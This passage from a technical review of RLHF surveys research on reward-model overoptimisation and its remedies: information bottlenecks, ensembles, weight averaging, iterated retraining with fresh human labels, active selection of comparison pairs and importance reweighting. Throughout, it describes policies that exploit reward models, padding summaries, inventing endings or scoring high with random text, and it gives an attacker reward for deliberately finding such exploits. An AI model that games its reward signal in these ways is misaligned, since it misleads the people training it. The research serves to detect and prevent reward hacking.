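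The original tests of InfoRM included simulations with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four language models and 15 datasets. In GPT-4's evaluations, policies trained with InfoRM outperformed those trained with a standard reward model. The researchers also found that answers which exploited the reward model lay unusually far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's compressed representation. Developers can use this distance as a warning sign and penalise it during policy optimisation.

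Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from a small number of factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\, \Phi_k$$

Here θₖ is how strongly the answer shows factor k, and Φₖ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative, and the model's prior puts most of them close to zero. An answer's score therefore comes from a few factors, and the weight of a factor that contributes little across the dataset tends to shrink to zero. The model learns a probability distribution for each quantity, so it can represent uncertainty about the score. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better accuracy on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives.

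Both methods should reduce the influence of accidental details, but length is harder to remove because it predicts the label. A bottleneck keeps information that helps prediction, and a sparse model keeps a factor that explains many comparisons. Either method would discard length only if the model had already captured what made the longer answers better, so that length added nothing to the prediction. In the 70 per cent example, the model would have to recognise coverage accurately enough to predict the labellers' choices without using length. When coverage is hard to judge, length still helps prediction, so both methods tend to keep it.

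### Searching for exploits in advance

Adversarial training means finding examples that a reward model scores wrongly and adding them to its training data. Bukharin and colleagues use two reward models, a target and a second model for comparison, and scale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They begin by training a separate policy, the attacker, to write answers that the target scores highly and the other model scores badly. Its reward is

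$$R_{\text{attack}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and λ is usually greater than 1. The threshold T is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to that prompt. The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

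Suppose T is 0 and λ is 2. An answer without punctuation that scores 1.5 with the target and −2 with the second model gives the attacker a reward of 5.5. An excellent answer that scores 1.5 with both gives it −1.5, so the attacker learns to avoid good answers.

Next, they keep only the answers that the target scores above the threshold and whose value of r₁ − λr₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. Each remaining answer becomes the rejected side of a new comparison, without any human labelling. The preferred side is an answer from the starting policy that the target scored above average.

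Finally, they add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the attack succeeded against ordinary reward models on all the test prompts under a strict standard. The target had to score the answer above average, and the gold model had to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A policy trained for three times the ideal number of steps met this standard on 1.3 per cent of prompts. The attack also succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading public reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with random text in the middle.

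Bukharin and colleagues report that policies could train against the improved reward models for three times as many steps before overoptimisation appeared. This result matters most because the attacker's answers are far worse than those an ordinary policy usually produces, so fixing the reward models' errors on them might not have fixed milder exploits.

The method can miss errors that both reward models share. If both overrate padded answers, a padded answer might score 2 with each and earn the attacker −2, so the attacker will avoid the exploit instead of revealing it. The attack's failure after two rounds therefore shows only that this attacker can't find more disagreements between the two models. The automatic labels can also be wrong. If the second model underrates an unusual but good answer, the new reward model learns to reject it too.

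### Using several reward models at once

Disagreement between reward models can also help during policy optimisation. An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one. Developers usually train the members on the same comparisons in different orders, starting each scalar head from different random weights. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in 2017.

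Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k scores:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{penalised}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

The next table shows them applied to three summaries of the first-date post, with λ = 0.5. All three models overrate padding, and only Model 1 also overrates invented endings.

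| Summary | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Invented ending | −1 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.79 |
| Padded | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Averaging the scores reduces the effect of Model 1's mistake but still ranks the invented ending above the full summary, because one very large error outweighs two sensible scores. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance corrects the order. None of the three methods helps with padding, because all the models overrate it by similar amounts, so the variance is tiny and even the lowest score is too high.

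Combining scores also requires the ensemble members to use the same zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. If Model 1 scored every summary of this post 5 points higher than the other models did, its score would almost never be the lowest, so it would rarely affect the worst-case score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The variance penalty is also sensitive to scale, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

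### What ensembles fix

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of them. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and variance-penalised ensembles showed no overoptimisation, but ensembles that averaged their members' scores overoptimised when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and by up to 75 per cent when they were noisy.

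Coste and colleagues found that, with PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. From each language model, they trained five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but disagreed about new answers. Given 16 answers to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time.

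Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for those with different pretraining. Under policy optimisation, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

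However, every ensemble could still be exploited in the ways described at the start of this section. Half the answers still became lists, and summaries still doubled in length. Optimisation moved the policy towards answers unlike any in the training comparisons, on which all the ensemble members made the same mistake.

The two studies are compatible because they could detect different errors. Five reward models trained on randomly reversed labels memorise them differently, so their errors partly cancel. But if human labellers all slightly prefer longer answers, every model in the ensemble learns the same bias. A simulation can't reveal this problem, because it counts the gold reward model's own biases as true quality. Coste and colleagues' result is good evidence that ensembles handle random errors, but their experiment left out most of the errors that ensembles fail to correct in practice.

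A variance penalty also has drawbacks when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, so strong disagreement was a good sign of poor quality, but it was only −0.05 for the starting policy's ordinary answers. A penalty would therefore add noise to most of the comparisons that GRPO or PPO makes early in training. A developer could reduce this noise by penalising only unusually high disagreement.

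Another problem is that five full reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share one network and differ only in their scalar heads or in small added sets of weights. It cites evidence that the added weights work better than separate heads. Sharing more of the network saves more memory and computation but probably makes the members' errors more alike. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

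### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combine several reward models into one network. They fine-tune each from the same pretrained model with slightly different settings, then average the corresponding weights. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

Averaging the weights of reward models works because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned networks close together. Without this, the averaged model would normally be useless, because each network can arrange its internal features differently. Ramé and colleagues found that when they interpolated between the weights of two reward models, the resulting model's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the original two accuracies.

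Their theory suggests that weight averaging also reduces the influence of features that only a few training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, its influence is proportional to p when developers average the scores and to p² when they average the weights. Suppose 90 per cent of runs learn to reward coverage and 20 per cent learn to reward some chance pattern among mislabelled examples. Averaging scores gives coverage 4.5 times the influence of the chance pattern, while averaging weights gives it about 20 times.

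They checked this by reversing a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. It also did slightly better on summaries from unfamiliar policies, by less than a percentage point in the example they plot in detail.

The improvement in policy optimisation was much larger. In comparisons judged by a language model, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4 per cent of the time. The policy's scores from a separate reward model still fell eventually, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but did not raise the peak score.

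Weight averaging can't remove a preference for length that every run learns, because with p = 1 the preference has a weight of 1 under either method. Weight averaging also depends on shared pretraining, while the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues gained most from different pretraining, so developers can't easily combine the efficiency of weight averaging with the diversity of those ensembles.

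### Who judged the improvement

Very little of this evidence comes from people comparing the finished policies. The table shows where the preferences came from and what was used to judge whether a method worked.

| Study | Source of the training labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold reward model | The same gold reward model |
| Ramé and colleagues | Language model | The same language model, and a larger reward model |
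| Eisenstein and colleagues | People, for summaries and helpfulness | Larger reward model trained on the same data, and another language model |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Gold reward model in one set of tests, existing preference data in another | Gold reward model in simulation; people and two language models for attacks on public reward models |
| Miao and colleagues | Human preference data | GPT-4 |
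| Lamparth and colleagues | None new, since they used a public reward model | Questions with known answers, for the length penalty |

Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when the judge was a language model that had never seen the comparisons than when it was the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Judges that share training data with the reward model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the reported gains may be too high.

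Human judgements alone wouldn't show whether a reward model is harder to exploit, because hurried raters who favoured long answers when labelling the data would probably favour them again when comparing the policies. A better test would have people compare answers of similar length, with time and tools to check the facts, and would also record how the policies' confidence, formatting and agreement with users changed.

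## Retraining with new human labels during policy training

Reward models are retrained in rounds mainly so that people can label kinds of output that were missing from earlier training comparisons. If none of those comparisons contain invented or padded summaries, every reward model in an ensemble can overrate them. Once the policy starts writing such summaries, people can judge them, and the next reward model can be trained on their labels.

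### One round, step by step

In the earlier example with three possible summaries of the first-date post, the reward model correctly scored the thin summary 0 and the full one 1, but gave the invented ending 2 instead of −1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy wrote the invented ending 88 per cent of the time and the full summary 12 per cent.

To begin a new round, the developers sample pairs of summaries from this policy. About 21 per cent of the pairs contain one full summary and one invented ending. Only about one in 5,000 pairs from the starting policy contained any invented ending. Labellers compare the two summaries in each pair. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a quality difference of 2 they prefer the full summary nearly nine times in ten.

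Next, the developers merge the new comparisons with the old ones, because the old set contains almost no invented endings and the new set contains almost no thin summaries, which the current policy has stopped writing. A reward model trained only on the new comparisons might overrate thin summaries, and the policy could then go back to writing them.

The developers retrain the reward model on the merged data. Ziegler and colleagues started each time from the original language model with a new scalar head and made a single pass through all the labels they had. Continuing from the previous reward model would have repeated the older comparisons, which increases the risk of overfitting.

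In the example, the retrained model scores the invented ending −1. If the developers then optimise again from the starting policy with the same β, the new optimal policy produces the full summary more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Average true quality rises from −0.76 to 1.00, and the KL divergence falls from 7.9 to 1.2 nats.

One round is enough here because there is only one exploit. A real policy can write far more kinds of answers, and after the correction it may find another exploit that the merged comparisons don't cover.

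Labelling also gets harder when the policy keeps changing. The company that supplied labels to Ziegler and colleagues mixed in test questions with agreed answers to catch careless workers. These questions used texts from the original language model, so they looked less like the real work as training went on. In an earlier version of the project, labellers scored texts from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the new policy's texts. Comparisons between two answers from the same policy should drift less, since a labeller's general standard affects both answers equally.

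### Why the reward model needs recent answers

A short calculation shows how old comparisons can fail a new policy. For one prompt, let μ(y) be the share of answer y among the answers in the comparisons, and let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on it. The average error on the policy's own answers is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; C \sum_y \mu(y)\,e(y), \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

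C measures coverage, and it is low when every answer the policy often gives is also common in the comparisons. In the example, the optimised policy wrote the invented ending 88 per cent of the time, but only 0.01 per cent of the summaries in the comparisons had one, so C was 8,800. The reward model's average error was 0.0003 points on the starting policy's summaries and 2.64 points on the optimised policy's, exactly 8,800 times as large.

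Suppose half the answers in the merged data come from the starting policy and half from the optimised one. Each answer's share of the data is then at least half its probability under either policy, so C is at most 2 for both. If k policies contribute equally, C is at most k for each of them.

New comparisons collected during training only have to cover the policies that optimisation reaches, whereas a fixed dataset would have to cover every policy it might reach. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also count poor coverage among the weaknesses of methods that always draw answers from the same distribution.

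However, the merged data come from earlier policies, and developers need the reward model to be accurate for the next one. In the example, the next policy almost always writes the full summary, which makes up about 21 per cent of the merged data, so C is only 4.8. If the next policy moved to a kind of summary that neither earlier policy wrote, C could be in the thousands again. Changing the policy less in each round reduces this risk but requires more rounds.

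Good coverage also doesn't correct labellers' biases, such as a preference for padded text. And if the current policy never writes an excellent summary, labellers can't choose one.

### What projects with human labels found

Christiano and colleagues tested the value of later labels by repeating their experiments with all the labels collected at the start. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for most Atari games. Performance was poor, and one of these runs produced the endless volleys in Pong. Their usual procedure still gathered more labels early than late, with the labelling rate falling by about half each time the length of the run doubled. This gave the policy a reasonable reward model from the outset and left some labels for situations it reached only later.

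Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison with human labels on text. They trained one policy with labels collected throughout optimisation (online) and another with the same number of labels on the original model's texts (offline). The table shows how often people preferred each policy's output, as a percentage.

| Task | Labels | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
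| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52 | 48 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64 | 36 |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65 | 35 |

(The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64.) New labels made no clear difference to style, perhaps because recognising cheerful text takes so few labels that the original ones were enough. They seemed to help with summaries, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels won only 40 per cent of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so two training runs can probably differ by this much through chance alone.

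Constant updating also caused practical problems. Labelling, reward model training and policy optimisation ran at the same time, so a bug in one stopped all three, and the team often had to return to offline training to find it. Labels had to arrive quickly, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from their labels. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame this for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

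They concluded that developers should work in rounds, keeping the reward model fixed within each round and collecting new labels only between rounds. Each round can take as long as the checks require, and developers can test each part separately. Later projects mostly adopted this procedure.

Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 followed a similar procedure. The researchers expected later policies to produce high-scoring answers, a range in which the reward model had little data. They also worried that optimisation makes a policy's answers more alike, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

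The later comparisons were harder to judge. A reward model trained on all the data was 74 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons from the early models, 70 per cent on those from models that used best-of-n, and 67 per cent on those from the retrained policies. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model was getting worse.

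The weekly updates produced a much better assistant, but that assistant also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers compared two policies, each with 52 billion parameters. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally between early models, best-of-n and retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

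This comparison is the best evidence with human labels that the source of the answers matters as well as their number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the retrained policies, because best-of-n answers made up as much of the new data as the retrained policies' answers did. The prompts for policy optimisation also came from each dataset's own conversations, so the second policy was trained on different prompts from the first. The comparison also used only one pair of training runs.

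Training in repeated rounds, with new human labels in each, has since become common. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives Claude and Meta's Llama models, including Llama 2, as examples of real systems trained this way. Their success shows that the method is practical, but measuring how much the rounds contributed would require matched runs without them.

### How much several rounds should gain

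Gao and colleagues used their law for a single round to predict what several rounds would achieve. That law gives a gold score of d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty. If the policy covers the distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes the score for a distance of d/k:

$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

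The rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold score. They leave the α term unchanged. If Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two terms is right, this means new rounds help with unfamiliar answers but not with random noise in the scores.

The peak of the new curve is where its slope, α − β − β log(d/k), equals zero. This gives

$$d^* = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_k(d^*) = \beta\, d^* = k\,\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

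The distance to the peak and the peak's height are both k times their single-round values. KL divergence is the square of the distance, so it is k² times as large at the peak. The table uses the earlier coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4. The last column shows the score if the policy stops at 20 nats, regardless of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | KL divergence at the peak | Peak gold score | Gold score at 20 nats |
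|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 nats | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80 nats | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 321 nats | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1,285 nats | 14.3 | 5.5 |

This is because each new reward model returns the policy to the start of the single-round curve, where a given distance produces the most improvement.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, because the law itself is wrong at very short distances. At a fixed distance, the formula predicts that the score rises without limit as the number of rounds grows. But if the starting policy's quality is normally distributed, even a perfect reward model can't raise it by more than 1.41 standard deviations per unit of distance. In the example, the formula predicts that a policy at 20 nats would pass that limit with 13 rounds.

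They also make two assumptions that they didn't test. One is that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good for its policy as the first one was for the starting policy, even though the answers have become harder to tell apart. If each round needs as many new labels as the first, four rounds use four times as many labels as one. It would then be fairer to compare them with a single round whose reward model was trained on all those labels, since the extra labels would have improved its coefficients too.

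The other assumption is that the policy's final distance from its starting point is the sum of the distances it moves in each round. This is plausible if every round moves the policy further in the same direction. But if training with a new reward model makes the policy drop its invented endings, the policy moves partly back towards its starting point, and the final distance is less than the sum.

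### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the kind of experiment Gao and colleagues had called for. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of tools and data for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the team collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

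The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could move hundreds of nats from where they started. This makes overoptimisation easy to see, though a careful developer would normally stop training sooner. The experiments compared options for three decisions developers face in each round.

| Decision | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
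| Which reward models to use | The latest, the average or lowest score of all of them, or one model with their averaged weights | The latest, if trained on all the data |
| Where to start the policy | The starting policy, the last policy, or a blend of weights | The starting policy |

When each round used all the data and restarted the policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Gold scores also rose, but for most methods they rose more slowly after three rounds. The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts the same gain from every round, so either at least one of its assumptions failed or the method was too different for it to apply. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, but the most reliable method restarts the policy each time, so its distances don't accumulate across rounds.

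### Keeping the old comparisons

Training on all the comparisons gave the best gold scores, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on a sample of constant size did slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone. It made little difference whether the sample repeated some prompts or used each one once.

By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the data collected so far had four times as many comparisons as the others. Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the extra data, which fits the earlier evidence that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. They didn't test 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from collecting comparisons in rounds.

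The results from training on only the latest comparisons better separate the effect of newer answers from the effect of more data. The fourth-round reward model trained this way had no more comparisons than the first-round one, yet its policy did much better at high KL divergences. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The newer answers must account for most of that difference. This version had only four seeds, but the result agrees with Anthropic's comparison, which also held the amount of data constant.

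The old comparisons probably matter more when the policy restarts. It again produces answers like those from earlier rounds before it produces better ones, so the reward model has to judge both. Keeping the old comparisons means more reward model training per round. Over four rounds of 1,000 new comparisons each, one pass per round through the growing dataset processes 10,000 comparisons, against 4,000 if each round uses only its own. The extra training is usually small next to the work of policy optimisation and human labelling.

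Combining the reward models from different rounds was a less effective way to keep old information. At 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights did not do clearly better than using the latest model alone. An earlier reward model was not trained on the current policy's answers, so it may still overrate an exploit that the latest model has learned to score low. Averaging would then bring back part of that error.

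Larger reward models helped, and with 160 million parameters, the ensembles that used the average or lowest score improved the most. By the fourth round, they came close to the method that kept all the comparison data. However, these ensembles require running every past reward model during policy optimisation, whereas keeping the data requires running only one.

### Restarting the policy

Continuing from the last policy saves computation and keeps what the policy has learned, including any exploits of the reward model. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth. Policies that restarted kept improving with the same method of sampling comparisons.

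They attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy spreads its probability over fewer answers. In the next round, labellers mostly see pairs of similar answers, so their labels provide less information. The policy also learns slowly because its answers to a prompt all receive nearly the same score.

A compromise is to start the new round between the old starting point and the policy that came out of it:

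$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the policy simply continues. Blended policies improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but they didn't catch up with restarted ones within four rounds. In the runs with the worst overoptimisation, blending couldn't rescue the policy.

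Restarting also has a drawback, because each round must repeat all the earlier optimisation before it can go further. Wolf and colleagues think blending might overtake restarting after more rounds. Their policies trained for a fixed number of steps and often went well past their best point, which is the worst case for any method that builds on the last policy. If developers stopped each round near its peak, continuing from the last policy might work much better. The formula of Gao and colleagues also requires this, since a round that ends below zero subtracts from the total.

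Every method still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. To look beyond average scores, the team also measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed, using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, this discrepancy fell at first, then rose at high KL divergences, once the policy was producing answers unlike those in the latest comparisons. The rise was fastest in the first round. Retraining had moved the point of failure to higher KL divergences, much as the coverage argument predicts.

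### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers can also get more from each label by carefully choosing which pairs of answers to compare. Usually they draw two answers from the policy at random, which is called passive exploration. Many of these pairs give the reward model little new information. For example, when Asghari and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of a comment, one possible pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

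Active exploration uses the reward model to find more useful pairs. It needs an estimate of uncertainty, such as disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

Disagreement between ensemble members is different from a prediction of 50 per cent. If all the members predict that people will split evenly over two summaries, the reward model is confident that the choice is a matter of taste, and another label would add almost no information. If half the members predict 95 per cent and half predict 5 per cent, the average is also 50 per cent, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

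Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared passive exploration with three active methods:

- Boltzmann exploration uses one reward model and no uncertainty estimate. It favours answers with high scores.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most between ensemble members.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one member at random and takes its favourite answer, then draws again until another member has a different favourite. People compare the two favourites.

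An example shows how the last two methods differ. Suppose three ensemble members score four summaries of the first-date post.

| Summary | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Warm | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Garbled | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Off-topic | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Infomax selects the garbled and off-topic summaries for people to compare. The members give the garbled summary a 5, 95 and 50 per cent chance of winning, and these predictions have a variance of 0.14, the highest of any pair. But every member already ranks both summaries below the other two, so the label won't help to find the best one. Thompson sampling always selects the full and warm summaries, because each ranks first for at least one member. The variance for that pair is only 0.05, but the label helps determine which summary the policy should write.

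In the experiments, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and each method chose two of them. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, simulated the labeller. It was deliberately inconsistent, giving the same pair the same label twice only about 62 per cent of the time. The reward model being trained updated after every 32 labels. To test it, the team had it choose the best of 100 answers to each new prompt and measured how often the simulated labeller preferred its choice to an ordinary answer.

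Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect is because it keeps requesting labels for answers already known to be poor. Of the methods they tried that don't use uncertainty estimates, Boltzmann exploration did best. On one prompt, however, it favoured the wrong one of two answers and never corrected the mistake. Thompson sampling also ranked the two answers wrongly for a while, but its uncertainty about them remained high, and it eventually ranked them correctly.

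The experiment kept the language model fixed and trained only small networks on top of its representations, using the labels. All the methods eventually stopped improving. The saving therefore applies to training a reward model for best-of-n, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy is also being trained.

Choosing which pairs to label by uncertainty hasn't always helped. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. In some of their tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called it a crude approximation to choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in each label.

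Human labellers may also find the most informative pairs hard to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore lists ease of answering as a separate criterion for choosing pairs. It also lists variety, because labels for the most uncertain pairs in a batch may all give nearly the same information. Another criterion is the time it takes to find a pair, because a labeller may be waiting. A simulated labeller compares two garbled summaries as easily as two good ones, so simulations probably overstate the benefit of unusual pairs.

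### Updating both models as labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues combined active exploration with a changing policy. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human labels. They collected labels in batches of 64, one for each prompt, and compared four schemes.

| Scheme | Source of the answers | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after collecting all the labels |
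| Periodic | Latest policy | Both models retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Both models adjusted after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy, with pairs chosen by uncertainty | As in the online scheme |

In the last scheme, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which adds less than 5 per cent to the reward model's parameters, is then used to pick the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. This is the infomax rule, which did poorly in the long run in the earlier experiment. It may work better here because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of the 16 answers are too bad to be worth labelling. The team did not report comparing it with Thompson sampling, so this explanation is a guess.

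All three alternatives did much better than the offline scheme, and the information-directed one did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline scheme's performance with 200,000. Some of that reduction comes from using the current policy's answers and some from choosing which pairs to label.

Frequent updates needed an extra safeguard against collapse. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and lowering the learning rate only delayed this. For each answer in a pair, the policy's training signal was the reward model's predicted chance that it would win, minus one half. If one answer had a 70 per cent chance, the signals were +0.2 and −0.2. The team added a small positive number to both. Adding 0.05, for example, would give +0.25 and −0.15, so training would push the better answer's probability up more strongly than it pushed the worse one's down.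 This prevented the collapse in their runs, though they don't explain why.

They also kept the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights rather than to the starting policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move, so the method relies more on new labels to catch cases where the policy exploits the reward model.

Asghari and colleagues predict that the saving will grow with scale, and that a million labels used their way would match a billion used offline. This is a very long extrapolation, since their offline results stop at 200,000 labels, one five-thousandth of a billion. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the matching number of offline labels must grow as the number of online labels raised to the power 2.2. If the true exponent were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

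The tenfold saving is better supported and agrees with the earlier result for a fixed language model. But in both experiments the simulated labeller also judged the finished policy, so learning to satisfy the labeller's biases would count as an improvement. Asghari and colleagues also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results. A trial with human labellers could test the saving directly by giving a passive and an active scheme the same budget of paid labelling time and having different people judge the two policies.

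## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Collecting new human labels costs money and delays training, so several methods update the reward model without them. Answers from the current policy are easy to generate and are what the reward model now has to score, but these methods still need another source of information about which answers people would prefer.

| Update | What the reward model trains on | Source of information about preferences |
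|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Old comparisons, with more weight on pairs the current policy is likely to write | The original labellers |
| Agreement labels | New answers, with the most common kind labelled as better | The policy's own habits |
| Newer-policy labels | Answers from an old and a new policy, with the new one's labelled as better | The old reward model, through the policy trained on it |
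| Self-ranked pairs | New answers, ranked by the reward model itself | The reward model's scores, plus what another network represents about the text |
| Recalibration | New output, matched against human judgements of the same material | The original labellers |

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original comparisons but change how much weight each one gets in training. They do this because a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data, but a different approximation may be better for a later policy's answers.

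Suppose a reward model can only score a summary by multiplying its length by a number learned in training. The starting policy mostly writes 20 to 40 words, where longer summaries are better, so the learned number is positive. A later policy writes 80 to 100 words, where shorter summaries are better, so the best number for its summaries is negative. The learned number stays positive however many of the starting policy's summaries people compare. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. A more flexible model that could represent preference rising and then falling with length would eventually learn both, because the starting policy occasionally writes long summaries too.

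The remedy is importance weighting, a standard way to use data from one distribution to estimate something about another. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the current one. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write a pair of answers, that pair counts ten times as much. The probabilities of the prompt and of the labeller's choice cancel, because neither depends on the policy. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons between the current policy's own answers.

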